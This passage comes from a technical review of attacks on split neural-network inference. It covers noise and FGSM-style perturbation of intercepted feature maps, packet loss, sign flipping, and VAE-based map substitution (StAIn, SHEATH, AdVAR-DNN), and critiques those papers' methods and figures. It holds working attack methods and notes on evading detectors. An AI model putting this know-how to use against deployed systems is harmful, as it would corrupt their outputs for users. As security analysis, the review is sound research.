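times that size. This comes to about 2, 7, 120 and 520 for the four levels. The order and the jumps roughly match the measured losses, so the linear model does reasonably well here, although a spike of 320 is probably far outside the range where a single w describes the tail.

On the same assumptions, an aligned disturbance could match the extreme noise by moving each of the 100,352 numbers by only 0.005. This figure is a calculation, and nobody has measured it. Yousefi and Debroy do not report the size of the feature values at layer 20, so it is impossible to tell whether a disturbance of 0.17 is small or large.

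Adding Gaussian noise to every number in a feature map can do much more damage, and an attacker needs no knowledge of the network to do it. Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, split a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and added noise with standard deviation σ to its feature maps, as a device might do to protect privacy. Accuracy fell from about 89 percent without noise to below 50 percent at σ = 1.1 and about 35 percent at σ = 1.5. Random guessing would give 10 percent.

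They then placed a small trained network, an adapter, between the head and the link, without changing the head or the tail. With the adapter, accuracy was about 88 percent at σ = 1.0 and above 84 percent at 1.5. The scale problem may have helped the defender here. Since σ was fixed, the adapter may have gained some of this accuracy by sending larger numbers, which would raise the margin but not the noise.

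Very small errors have little effect. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a study of splitting networks across unreliable edge hardware, found that faults in the lowest bit of a value rarely changed the output, while faults in the high-order and sign bits reduced accuracy far more.

### Lost packets

Engineers have studied lost packets more thoroughly than deliberate tampering, and a lost packet is also a disturbance. If the receiver fills the gap with zeros, each missing number h_i changes by −h_i. Suppose each number goes missing independently with probability p, and the receiver divides the surviving numbers by 1 − p to keep the scores right on average. In a linear tail, the error in B's lead then has a standard deviation of

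√(p / (1 − p)) · √(Σ (w_i h_i)²)

The first factor is 0.5 at 20 percent loss and 1.2 at 60 percent, but reaches 3 at 90 percent. A network with many numbers that each contribute a little should therefore tolerate heavy losses and then fail quickly.

In *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks*, Itahara, Nishio and Yamamoto (2021) studied the effect of lost packets on a network modelled on VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 and split after its first block. The device shuffled the block's output values before putting them in packets, so that a lost packet left scattered gaps, and the receiver rescaled what arrived. Without special training, accuracy fell by more than 10 points only when over 60 percent of the packets were missing. Training with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero, made the fall much smaller. Splitting the network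 closer to the output also preserved more accuracy at high packet-loss rates.

Okada and Nishio's ResNet-18 got steadily worse as more data was lost, and collapsed when losses exceeded about 50 percent. Their receiver replaced the missing data with zeros, and they describe no rescaling, which may explain part of the difference.

The best split point is not always the latest. Mota, Merluzzi and Calvanese Strinati (2025), in *Collaborative Edge Inference via Semantic Grouping under Wireless Channel Constraints*, simulated 16 devices, each with a complete MobileNetV3-Small, that pooled feature maps when some of their pictures were partly hidden. Feature maps were sent in blocks of 40 numbers, and zeros replaced any block that was lost. Accuracy was almost independent of the loss rate when devices shared feature maps from points 4 and 12 in the network, but much more sensitive to it at points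 0 and 1. Each device also broadcast a query of 64 numbers, which determined whose feature maps it would use. Losing queries reduced accuracy nearly twice as much as losing feature maps at a similar rate, so an attacker might do more damage by targeting the queries.

The effect also depends on the task. According to *Latent-Space Inpainting for Packet Loss Concealment in Collaborative Object Detection* (2021), a packet loss of 5 percent reduces the accuracy of object detection, which has to locate objects as well as name them, by about 20 percent. The same loss reduces the accuracy of classifiers by up to about 5 percent, depending on the network.

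All these losses were random, but an attacker can choose which packets to destroy. Uyanik, Yeganli and Bajić (2023), in *Grad-FEC*, measured the difference this makes on a ResNet-50 split near its input, using 882 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Each feature map of 56 × 56 × 256 numbers filled 2,048 packets, each holding seven rows of one channel. They ranked the packets by importance, using gradients backpropagated through the tail. Accuracy changed little when the least important 60 percent of the packets were missing, but fell quickly when the most important packets were lost first.

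This also suggests that w is far from the even spread of a Gaussian, at least once each weight is multiplied by the feature value it acts on. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) reports similar evidence. Disturbing certain combinations of channels in early layers did most of the damage, and different pixel attacks largely shared the same combinations. Uneven weights reduce the advantage of an attacker who may change every number slightly, because most of those changes have little effect, but they help an attacker who can change only a few packets and knows which ones to pick.

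An attacker who can only intercept feature maps will have difficulty choosing what to disturb, because the known methods need information the attacker doesn't have. The ranking that Uyanik and colleagues used requires the tail's weights and its answer. They also trained a small network to estimate the ranking without either. This network worked nearly as well, but it needs the original image as input.

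## Can standard attacks be rebuilt without labels or the full model?

FGSM needs the correct class and the weights of the tail, and a dishonest device in the middle of a split network may have neither. *StAIn*, the study of such devices in horizontal collaboration, proposes replacing both with quantities the attacker can calculate from feature maps alone. It reports that the resulting attacks reduce accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. It is unclear whether these substitutes contribute to the damage, because large enough changes to a feature map will ruin accuracy anyway, and the paper seems to lack comparisons with crude noise.

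### An earlier test on capsule networks

Before StAIn, some of the same researchers published a shorter study, *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration* (Adeyemo, Khalid and colleagues, 2021). They asked whether a capsule network withstands noise in its feature maps better than an ordinary CNN. A capsule network (CapsNet) groups its numbers into short vectors called capsules, which are meant to preserve the information about features' position and orientation that pooling discards. Its last layer has one capsule per class, and the longest vector determines the predicted class. The attacker is an outside chip designer who implements some of the layers and has a validation set, but not the original training or test images.

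The researchers trained four networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. The networks were CapsNet, two small standard CNNs called LeNet and Mini-VGG, and ConvNet, a CNN they built with the same number of weights as CapsNet (8.2 million). They then altered the output of one layer at a time. In one attack, they added Gaussian noise with values between 0 and 1 to 25, 50 or 75 percent of the numbers in that output, which requires access only to that layer. In the other, they applied ordinary FGSM to the feature map, which requires labels and all the later layers. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, for some of the layers.

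| Network (clean accuracy) | Altered layer | Noise on 25% | Noise on 50% | Noise on 75% | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet (99.6) | First convolution | 99 | 98.8 | 92.3 | 8.9 |
| CapsNet | Primary capsules | 98.4 | 98.9 | 93.4 | 49.7 |
| CapsNet | Digit capsules (last layer) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18.9 |
| LeNet (99.1) | First convolution | 99 | 99 | 99 | 89.1 |
| LeNet | Second pooling | 99 | 75 | 50 | 78.8 |
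| LeNet | Dense | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 75.4 |
| Mini-VGG (99.1) | Fourth convolution | 99 | 75 | 50 | 76.8 |
| ConvNet (98.2) | Second pooling | 90 | 71 | 82 | 78.8 |
| ConvNet | Third convolution | 59.7 | 42 | 40 | 11.9 |

Noise did little harm in the early layers. Altering half of CapsNet's first-layer values with noise lowered accuracy by less than one point, while FGSM at the same layer reduced it to roughly the level of guessing. This is expected if the direction of a disturbance matters more than its size. At LeNet's dense layer, noise did more harm than FGSM, leaving accuracy at 5 percent compared with 75 percent, probably because the noise was much larger than the FGSM step. The paper describes ε only as small and gives no value, so readers can't check this explanation.

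LeNet's second pooling layer and Mini-VGG's fourth convolution have exactly the same three results, 99, 75 and 50, which could be a coincidence but looks more like a copying error. Accuracies of 4 or 5 percent are also strange for random noise on ten classes. If only a weighted sum lies between the altered numbers and the class scores, and the noise raises the score for "7" the most, then every 7 that the network classified correctly before will still be classified correctly, because the highest score has also gained the most. About one image in ten is a 7, so accuracy should not fall far below 10 percent, however strong the noise. This argument does not apply to CapsNet, which compares the lengths of vectors, but it may well apply to LeNet's dense layer. LeNet's 5 percent suggests that the noise depended on the image, that another ReLU came afterwards, or that the validation set was small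 or uneven.

### StAIn's three attacks

*StAIn* (IEEE Access, 2023) tests three attacks on LeNet, CapsNet, Mini-VGG and the larger VGG16. Each attack is run at two strengths, and the 62-point drop is an average over all of them.

One attack adds the Gaussian noise from the 2021 study, again with values between 0 and 1. Because this noise is never negative, it raises the average of the numbers as well as scattering them. The size of the rise depends on how the noise was kept within its limits. The study gives a standard deviation of 0.5, which presumably describes the noise before it was limited, since numbers between 0 and 1 can be that spread out only if half are exactly 0 and half exactly 1. If the noise was centred on zero and values outside the range were moved to the nearest limit, half of the chosen numbers do not change, and the average rise among the chosen numbers is about 0.2. If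 values outside the range were redrawn instead, the average rise is about 0.36. If the noise was centred on the middle of the range, the average rise is 0.5. The attack therefore combines random noise with a constant shift, and the two can affect a tail quite differently.

Another attack adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes only a few pixels of an image. The original method needs the whole network to calculate how strongly each pixel affects each class score. It then changes the pixels that most increase the score of the attacker's chosen class. StAIn's version instead treats the largest values in a feature map as the most important, and sets the top 1 or 5 percent of values to zero. In a 14 × 14 × 512 map, that is about 1,000 or 5,000 values.

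Setting values to zero removes evidence for the current answer but adds none for any other. In the toy network, erasing one of the four 3s lowers the winning score from 3 to 2.25, and erasing all of them produces a tie at zero. The answer can change only if the remaining values already give another class a higher score, which may be quite common in a network with many similar classes. Unlike the other two attacks, this one has no ε. "The largest 1 percent" means the same thing whatever units the layer uses, so the results are the easiest of the three to compare across layers and networks.

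The third attack, the modified FGSM, keeps the original formula but replaces the correct class with a pseudo-label calculated from the feature maps that the attacker can see.

### The modified FGSM, worked by hand

Take two feature maps of four numbers each:

A = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4)

B = (0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6)

The attacker wants to alter A and has B for comparison. In StAIn's printed algorithm, the attacker adds up the numbers in each map, which gives 1.2 and 2.6, and squares the difference:

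(1.2 − 2.6)² = 1.96

This is A's pseudo-label. The next step is the gradient of the loss. If the loss is the squared distance between each number a and the label, the gradient is 2(a − 1.96), or

(−3.52, −2.92, −3.72, −3.12)

If the attacker instead differentiates the squared difference between the two sums, every entry of the gradient is 2(1.2 − 2.6) = −2.8. Either way, every entry is negative, so the attack subtracts ε from every number in A. With ε = 0.1, A becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.0, 0.3).

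The paper's prose describes a different calculation, in which the label is the feature map farthest from A. Here that is B. The gradient is then 2(a − b) for each pair of numbers, or

(−1.4, 0.4, −1.4, −0.4)

FGSM moves A in the direction that increases the loss, so A becomes (0.1, 0.6, 0.0, 0.3) and its distance from B grows from 1.03 to 1.21. These are two different attacks, and the paper's description could refer to either.

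Neither version uses the tail. Their gradient comes only from comparing feature maps with one another, so unlike the gradient in ordinary FGSM, it contains no information about how the tail will respond.

On large maps, the printed algorithm almost always shifts every value by the same constant. If the averages of two maps with 100,352 numbers differ by 0.001, their sums differ by about 100 and the pseudo-label is about 10,000, far above any ordinary feature value. The attack then subtracts ε from every value, whatever the image, which an attacker could do without any saved maps, pseudo-labels or gradients. If the attacker instead differentiates the difference between the sums, the shift is upwards for a map with the larger sum, but it is still constant.

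A constant shift can still do damage. It changes the output of each filter in the next convolution by ε times the sum of the filter's weights. The edge-detecting filter from the first section has weights that add up to zero, so its output would not change. But a filter in VGG16's second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, which need not add up to zero. The effect could be larger after the last convolution, because max pooling preserves a constant shift and each unit in the dense layer that follows adds up 25,088 weighted inputs. If the average weight were just 0.001, a shift of ε would change the unit's total by about 25ε. So the modified FGSM may well reduce accuracy, but the pseudo-label would not be the reason.

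The version in the prose has a different problem. It seems to move in the wrong direction. In a linear tail, a step towards a map from another class reduces the current answer's lead over that class, so a step directly away increases it. FGSM moves away from the correct label. If the attacker replaces that label with a map that probably belongs to another class, the sign should be reversed so that the step goes towards the map. With ε = 0.1, that would turn A into (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5). Moving away could still help some third class, or produce values so unusual that the tail fails on them, but there is no obvious reason to prefer it.

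Moving either of the toy network's two feature maps away from the other turns the 3s into 3 + ε and the 0s into −ε, so the winning margin grows from 3 to 3 + 2ε. In the printed algorithm, the pseudo-label is zero because the two maps have the same sum, and the attack either changes nothing or raises the 3s. Neither version can flip the toy network's answer at any strength, although a simple step towards the other map can. Real tails are not linear and have more than two classes, so this does not prove that the attack fails on them, but a large measured drop needs a different explanation from the one the attack's name suggests.

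### What the reported drops can support

StAIn looks strongest when compared with white-box FGSM, the standard attack by someone who knows the whole network. The modified version often causes a larger drop. But the two attacks measure ε in different units, so similar values do not mean equal disturbances. The result is also surprising enough to call for caution, because in a linear tail with two classes, FGSM already produces the strongest disturbance that ε allows. With a nonlinear tail, another attack can sometimes beat FGSM, which takes a single large step and may overshoot. But if the modified attack beats FGSM often, it more likely made larger changes relative to what the network can tolerate.

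Settling this would require knowing the typical size of the feature values in each layer, which StAIn does not appear to report. For example, one common version of VGG16 takes pixels on a scale of 0 to 255, after subtracting the average colour, and another takes them on a scale of roughly −2 to 2. The same ε at the first layer could be negligible in the first version and serious in the second.

StAIn tested VGG16 at layers 1 and 17, which are the first and last convolutions in the usual count that includes pooling layers. The attack strength is uncertain even in the paper's own units, because it gives ε as both 0.5 and 0.05 for what look like the same VGG16 results. One value may be a misprint, but a tenfold difference in ε could easily be the difference between a serious attack and a harmless one.

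StAIn reports that VGG16 had a top-1 accuracy of 91.71 percent before the attack, meaning that the network's first guess was correct that often. This is puzzling too, because the usual figure for VGG16 on ImageNet is about 71 percent. The newer ResNet-50 networks that Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) split between two machines in *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context* reached at most 75.7 percent. VGG16 does reach about 90 percent in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses, so StAIn may have labelled a top-5 figure as top-1. It may also have used an easier selection of images or classes. If the accuracies under attack are top-5 figures as well, the drops understate how often the first guess changed, because they don't count an attack that moves the correct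 class from first place to third.

The two studies also have different results for CapsNet. StAIn reports drops of 47.2 and 63.1 points for Gaussian noise on 25 and 50 percent of the first layer's values. In the 2021 study, similar noise at the same layer caused drops of 0.6 and 0.8 points. Differences in training data, test data or noise size might explain part of the gap, but it is very large for what looks like nearly the same experiment. At least one set of results must depend heavily on a detail that the papers do not make clear.

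Some of StAIn's accuracy drops become smaller as the attack gets stronger. The same happens in the 2021 results, where accuracy falls from 90 to 71 percent and then rises to 82 as the noise on ConvNet's second pooling layer gets stronger. This 11-point rise could be due to chance if the researchers used one noise pattern for every image, because that pattern might happen to favour the right classes, and testing more images would not average that out. The choice of test images cannot explain the rise if the test set is of ordinary size, since with 10,000 images the standard error at this level of accuracy is about 0.4 points. Repeating each test with several noise patterns would show how much the results vary.

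The simplest and most useful missing test is to choose each sign at random, for the same layer and the same ε. If the modified FGSM did no more damage than that, the pseudo-labels would be worthless. The test would be quite sensitive because VGG16's first layer outputs 224 × 224 × 64 numbers, or about 3.2 million. In the linear model with Gaussian weights, getting just 51 percent of the signs right would produce a push almost 29 times as large as the typical push from random signs. Even slightly informative pseudo-labels should therefore do clearly better than random signs. A second test could subtract ε from every number to find out whether the attack is only a constant shift. For the saliency attack, the natural control is to erase a random 1 or 5 percent of the values. Going by the studies of packet loss, this would hardly affect a classifier, so a large drop in accuracy from erasing the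 largest values would be good evidence that size is a useful guide to importance.

A random control must also be as strong as the attack, or any attack will seem well designed by comparison. VGG19 withstood the weaker noise that Yousefi and Debroy tried, but not the strongest. Even perfect controls would not establish who could carry out the attacks in StAIn's main tests, since the device that computes the first layer has the image.

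### Noise matched to the feature map

A later paper deals with part of the scale problem. Asif, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *SHEATH*, were mainly interested in defending horizontal collaboration, but first measured how much damage noise could do. Their attacker controls a device that computes one layer, and knows that layer's input, output and weights. The noise depends on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the feature map itself:

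I′ = I + G(μ, s·σ) · B(p)

I is the original feature map and I′ is the altered one. B(p) randomly selects a fraction p of the map's values, and G draws Gaussian noise with mean μ and standard deviation s·σ for each of them. The noise therefore scales with the feature values, so the same s and p have the same meaning in any layer.

But the noise still isn't centred on zero. Its mean is the mean of the feature map, so the average of the altered map should rise from μ to (1 + p)μ. The measurements agree almost exactly. They are for s = 50 percent, with half of the numbers altered:

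| Network and data | Mean before | Mean after | Predicted mean | Standard deviation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeCNN, MNIST | 0.867 | 1.295 | 1.300 | 1.42, 1.49 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1.072 | 1.606 | 1.607 | 1.59, 1.67 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion | 1.106 | 1.656 | 1.659 | 1.23, 1.35 |

EdgeCNN is a small network that the researchers designed for the study. Asif and colleagues describe the changes in these statistics as minimal and conclude that the attack is stealthy. The standard deviation changed little, but the mean rose by half, which a receiver could easily detect by averaging the numbers. Their threat model describes an attacker who leaves both the mean and the variance unchanged, but their noise does not do this. Such an attack is possible, since swapping the two channels of the toy network changes neither statistic and still flips the answer.

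The accuracy figures help separate the effect of the noise's mean shift from that of its random spread. EdgeCNN's accuracy was 98.9 percent without noise. With 65 percent of the numbers altered, apparently in both the first and the third convolution, it fell to 85.5 percent for s = 10 percent, 18.4 percent for s = 50 percent and 12.5 percent for s = 90 percent. The noise has the same mean in all three tests, so most of the damage at the higher settings must come from the larger spread. In this network, at least, a mean shift with little added spread lowers accuracy by about 13 points. Similar tests with StAIn's noise would show which part matters there.

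Asif and colleagues also tried a polarity switch, which reverses the sign of some of the numbers without changing their size. Like erasing the largest values, it requires no label, tail or ε. Accuracy fell to 10.4 percent when they reversed the signs of 75 percent of the numbers, 6.3 percent at 85 percent and 4.2 percent at 95 percent. The accuracies below 10 percent have a simple explanation, unlike those in the 2021 study. In a linear tail without constant terms, reversing the signs of a random share p of the numbers multiplies each score by 1 − 2p on average. At p = 0.95 the factor is −0.9, which roughly reverses the ranking of the classes, so the correct one tends to come last.

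An attacker who knows nothing about labels or weights can therefore make a network useless, provided that nobody checks the feature map for negative values. After a ReLU every number should be zero or positive, so a negative value would reveal the polarity switch. It would also reveal the modified FGSM wherever that attack subtracts ε from a zero.

### A search that uses the image after all

Esposito and colleagues removed the label from FGSM in another way. Their loss is the norm of the feature map, ‖H(X)‖, where H is the head and X is the image. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of this norm with respect to the image, moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the norm, and sends the new feature map to the tail. The attacker stops when the tail's answer changes.

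The attack computes its gradient without the correct class, but the attacker has the image and the head's weights and can query the tail as often as necessary. The paper describes a threat to the wireless link between head and tail, but its algorithm edits pixels and then runs the head on the edited image, so it is a pixel attack. The researchers used it to produce examples for a program that distinguishes attacks from hardware faults. They ran 300 steps on each of 50 ImageNet photographs and report that this changed the predicted class of most of them, but they don't give an exact rate.

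An attacker who had only the feature map and used the same loss would increase the map's norm, which grows fastest in the direction of the map itself. After a ReLU, the attack would therefore add ε to every positive value and leave the zeros unchanged. There is no particular reason for this to change the prediction. In a linear tail without constant terms, for example, doubling every feature value doubles every score, so the same class wins. Esposito and colleagues' version succeeds because the attacker sees the tail's prediction after each step and can keep going. This feedback replaces the label used in ordinary FGSM, and StAIn's attacker does not have it.

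### Replies and replications

No independent group seems to have repeated StAIn's tests. Asif and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with StAIn, cite the 62 percent average drop as a reason to build a defence, but they did not run StAIn's modified attacks. They also attribute the figure to an attack on capsule networks, although only one of the four networks it covers is a capsule network. Two years later, Yousefi and colleagues tried to cause misclassifications with even less knowledge, but they do not discuss StAIn or compare their attack with it. They describe research on intermediate data as focused on reconstructing inputs and models.

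The closest thing to a reply is *Detection and Mitigation of Subtle Feature-map Attacks* (Patel, Hasan and Rahman, 2024), also from the same circle of researchers. Patel et al. looked for weaknesses in existing attacks on collaborative networks and found that many are not subtle. ReLU sets a large share of each feature map to zero, so a defender who checks those zeros can easily spot an attack that changes them. With some prior knowledge of the network's normal feature maps, their detector reached 95 percent accuracy.

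*SHEATH*, which appeared in the same year as that paper and shares two of its authors, argues the opposite, that the growing proportion of zeros makes attacks on deeper layers harder to detect. In Asif and colleagues' example, the proportion rises from 1 percent near the input to 81 percent after the third convolution. Patel and colleagues have the better argument for noise added to randomly chosen numbers. If 81 percent of the numbers should be zero, most of the altered ones will be former zeros, and a program can check whether the proportion of zeros has fallen below its usual level. StAIn's saliency attack is harder to catch this way because it only adds zeros, and at the lower setting it adds one for every hundred numbers.

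## Can an attacker learn from intercepted feature maps?

StAIn's attacker tries to work out in which direction to change a feature map, but has little information about this without the tail. Yousefi and colleagues avoid this problem with AdVAR-DNN, an attack that replaces the map. The attacker collects thousands of maps from the link to train a VAE, which then turns each new map into something close to the map of a different image. They tested the attack at 12 split points in three networks, and at 11 of those points accuracy under the full attack was 3 percent or less. But at several split points, the VAE copied maps so poorly that copying alone would have ruined accuracy, and replaying an old feature map would probably have worked as well.

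### Why the attacker needs no label

A randomly chosen saved map usually belongs to the wrong class, so it can cause an error without a label. If class c makes up a share p_c of the system's images, the probability of this is

1 − Σ_c p_c²

For 100 equally common classes, this equals the 99 percent in the earlier replay example. CIFAR-100, the source of all the test images, is balanced in this way. Its classes form 20 groups of five related classes, so 95 of the 99 wrong classes are outside the correct class's group. Most errors are therefore large ones, such as classifying a truck as a trout.

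Real cameras record less varied pictures. If 95 percent of the pictures show an empty corridor and 5 percent show a person, the formula gives 0.095, so a random substitute would rarely change the answer. But the lack of variety could also help an intruder, who could record a map while the corridor is empty and send it when they walk through. They would know what the map shows from when they recorded it.

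### Sorting the intercepted maps

The attacker needs a separate VAE for each layer, so if the split point moves, they must first sort their collection. Size does part of the work, since four of the 12 split points produce maps of a size that no other produces. For maps of equal size, Yousefi and colleagues used k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of groups, each gathered around its own average. They measured how well the groups separate with the silhouette score, which for one point is

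s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. At a score of 0.88, a is about 12 percent of b, and at 0.25 it is 75 percent.

| Maps to separate | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|
| VGG19 from MobileNet | 0.881 |
| VGG19, layer 16 from layer 20 | 0.763 |
| MobileNet, layer 40 from layer 63 | 0.875 |
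| Classes within VGG19 | 0.24 |
| Classes within MobileNet | 0.25 |

The silhouette score measures how compact the groups are, not whether each group holds the maps of one network. In the first comparison, one group was much larger than the other, which Yousefi and colleagues take as a sign that one network's features lie closer together. If both networks supplied the same number of maps, the difference in size could also mean that k-means put many maps in the wrong group. The share of maps sorted correctly would have been a better measure. Yousefi and colleagues also tried only two sources at a time, and neighbouring layers such as 18 and 20 of VGG19 may be harder to tell apart.

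Sorting the maps by layer matters little, because an eavesdropper could probably identify the split point from the link. The attack tests skipped the sorting and trained each VAE on maps from a known layer. The low scores for classes matter more in practice, because an attacker who can't group the maps by class can't choose which wrong answer to cause, at least not from the maps alone.

### Building and mixing the codes

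For a map of 14 × 14 × 512, the VAE's encoder takes in all 100,352 numbers, reduces them to 1,000 and then outputs 32 averages μ and 32 variances σ². These define a Gaussian distribution for each of the code's 32 numbers. The decoder goes the other way, from 32 numbers to 1,000 to 100,352. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖h − ĥ‖² + ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

where h is the original map and ĥ the decoder's copy. (The implementation averages the squared error over the map, which changes only the balance between the parts.) The first part rewards accurate copies. The second pulls the distribution of every code towards a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. This packs the codes close together, so that a point between two of them should also decode to a plausible map. Neither part involves a label or the victim's network.

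During the attack, the encoder turns the intercepted map into a code z₀. The attacker picks a target code zₜ, mixes the two and sends the decoder's output to the server:

z = (1 − α)z₀ + αzₜ

The toy network shows what α does. Its two feature maps differ only in which channel holds the 3s, so the code can be a single number z, with +1 for "bright on the right" and −1 for "bright on the left". If the decoder fills the first channel with 1.5 + 1.5z and the second with 1.5 − 1.5z, it copies both maps perfectly. Starting from a picture that is bright on the right, α = 0.2 gives scores of 2.4 and 0.6, and the network is still correct, but its confidence drops from 95 percent to 86. At α = 0.5 the scores tie. At α = 0.8 the network is wrong with 86 percent confidence. At α = 1 the decoder outputs exactly the other picture's map, and the network is wrong with 95 percent confidence.

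The choice of zₜ is less clear than the rest of the method. Yousefi and colleagues describe it both as the code of another map in the attacker's collection and as a random draw from the VAE's learned distribution. In a preliminary trial on small images of printed characters, they picked at random from the ten "farthest" codes. The distance they describe compares each code's distribution with the standard Gaussian, regardless of the current image, so the same ten codes might serve as targets for every image. None of these ways of choosing zₜ requires a label.

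### Damage from copying and damage from substitution

Yousefi and colleagues adapted three pretrained networks to CIFAR-100 and trained a VAE for each split point on the feature maps of 50,000 images. At α = 0, the attacker makes no deliberate change, and the tail receives the VAE's reconstruction of the map. Accuracies are in percent, and losses are in percentage points.

| Network (clean accuracy) | Layer | Honest copy (α = 0) | Full attack (α = 1) | Lost to copying | Further loss at α = 1 |
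|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (77.97) | 3 | 13 | 3 | 65.0 | 10 |
| AlexNet | 6 | 44 | 1 | 34.0 | 43 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 36 | 0 | 42.0 | 36 |
| AlexNet | 10 | 41 | 0 | 37.0 | 41 |
| VGG19 (82.2) | 12 | 19 | 1 | 63.2 | 18 |
| VGG19 | 16 | 50.06 | 42.45 | 32.1 | 7.6 |
| VGG19 | 18 | 67 | 0 | 15.2 | 67 |
| VGG19 | 20 | 78 | 0 | 4.2 | 78 |
| MobileNet (69.4) | 20 | 2 | 1 | 67.4 | 1 |
| MobileNet | 40 | 4 | 0 | 65.4 | 4 |
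| MobileNet | 50 | 15.5 | 0 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| MobileNet | 63 | 7.84 | 1 | 61.6 | 6.8 |

VGG19's layer 20 shows the attack's effect most clearly. Copying the map without changing its code lowers accuracy by only 4 points, so the fall from 78 percent to zero must come from changing the code. At MobileNet's layer 20, copying alone removes 67 of the 68 points, so the test reveals almost nothing about the attack. Accuracy at α = 1 would have been about as low with a perfect VAE, since a perfect copy of the wrong map also gives the wrong answer. But measuring the effect of mixing at lower strengths requires a VAE that copies well.

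Most of the copies are poor partly because the code is so small. If every VAE used 32 numbers, the largest maps, at VGG19's layer 12 and MobileNet's layer 20, would shrink by a factor of 12,544, and these two layers have some of the worst copies. Training on squared error also makes the VAE reproduce the numbers that vary most, which may not be the ones the tail relies on. Even at VGG19's layer 20, an unperturbed copy changed the network's answer from orchid to rose in one of the six examples that Yousefi and colleagues show.

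The decoder's final sigmoid may be another cause, because it limits every output to between 0 and 1. Feature maps can hold larger values, and the paper's name for MobileNet's layer 40 suggests that it is the direct output of a convolution, which normally includes negative values too. Unless the researchers rescaled the maps before training and reversed the scaling afterwards, which they do not mention, the decoder could not learn to copy that layer's maps well. A sigmoid also almost never outputs an exact zero, while ReLU outputs usually contain many, so a receiver might detect an attack on a ReLU layer's output by counting zeros.

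*Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an older VAE attack that was tested with a better control. It targets systems that already have a VAE between the camera and the classifier, for example to remove noise from pictures. The attacker replaces the VAE's decoder with one trained to output a picture that looks like the original but fools the classifier. The tests used 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, all of which the classifier named correctly both in the original and in an unmodified VAE's copy, so errors caused by poor copying could not count as successful attacks. The same filter would keep most of the test images at VGG19's layer 20, but only about 2 percent at MobileNet's layer 20.

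Wang and colleagues gave their attacker much more information, because the decoder learns from the gradients of the victim's classifier or of a substitute. When they trained it on the victim, it produced a chosen wrong class about 98 percent of the time on MNIST and almost always on CIFAR-10. With a substitute, the averages fell to about 38 and 58 percent. The VAE of Yousefi and colleagues learns only what feature maps look like, not what fools the classifier, so the errors come from sending the wrong feature map.

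This also casts doubt on one of their main conclusions, that deeper layers are more vulnerable. At α = 1, accuracy is between 0 and 3 percent at every layer except VGG19's layer 16. At α = 0.2, according to figures the researchers published later, VGG19 kept 14 percent accuracy when the attack was at layer 12 but 42 percent at layer 20. It kept more accuracy at the deeper layer because the VAE copied that layer better. Confidence in wrong answers does tend to grow with depth in AlexNet and VGG19, which matters to an attacker who wants to avoid triggering an alarm for low confidence.

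### One attack, two success rates

Those later figures come from Yousefi and Debroy, who describe the attack again in 2026 as the threat that their detector should catch. They write ν for the interpolation strength and give results as an attack success rate. In 2025, Yousefi and colleagues defined that rate as the percentage by which accuracy falls from its value at α = 0. The 2026 rates use the clean network as the baseline instead:

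success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

The difference is large wherever the VAE copies badly:

| Split point | Relative to the clean network | Relative to the honest copy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 96.2% | 76.9% |
| VGG19, layer 16 | 48.4% | 15.2% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 100% | 100% |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 98.6% | 50% |

With the clean network as the baseline, the attack "succeeds" 83 percent of the time at AlexNet's layer 3 and 97 percent at MobileNet's layer 20 even when ν is zero and the attacker isn't trying to change anything. The success rates in the 2025 paper don't seem to match its own definition either. The paper reports a success rate above 90 percent at every MobileNet layer once α is above 0.6, but a fall from 2 percent to 1 at layer 20 is a success rate of 50 percent by that definition.

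The 2026 tables probably restate the 2025 results rather than report a second experiment. AlexNet's layer 3 had 13 percent accuracy at α = 0 in 2025, and (77.97 − 13) / 77.97 is 83.33 percent, exactly the rate that Yousefi and Debroy report. The figures for VGG19's layer 12 and MobileNet's layer 20 match in the same way. The agreement between the 2025 and 2026 figures is therefore not evidence that the result would replicate.

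Working backwards from the rates gives accuracies of 13, 7, 3, 1, 2 and 3 percent for AlexNet's layer 3 at the six strengths from 0 to 1, all whole numbers to within rounding. Nearly all the other AlexNet and VGG19 figures are whole numbers too, and MobileNet's layer 50 has values such as 15.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Most of the tests may have used 100 or 200 images instead of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100's test set, or the researchers may have rounded the accuracies first. With 100 images, the true accuracy could be as high as about 3 percent when the result is zero, and a result near 40 percent has a standard error of 5 points. Chance could then easily explain the differences between AlexNet's layers 6, 8 and 10 at α = 0, but not the collapse at VGG19's layer 20.

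### The odd result at VGG19's layer 16

At VGG19's layer 16, accuracy fell only from 50 to 42 percent between α = 0 and α = 1, but this can't be because the layer resists the attack. At α = 1 the decoder works from zₜ alone, so the map that reaches the tail contains no information about the current picture. If the attacker chose zₜ without regard to the picture, the tail would be right only by chance, about 1 percent of the time.

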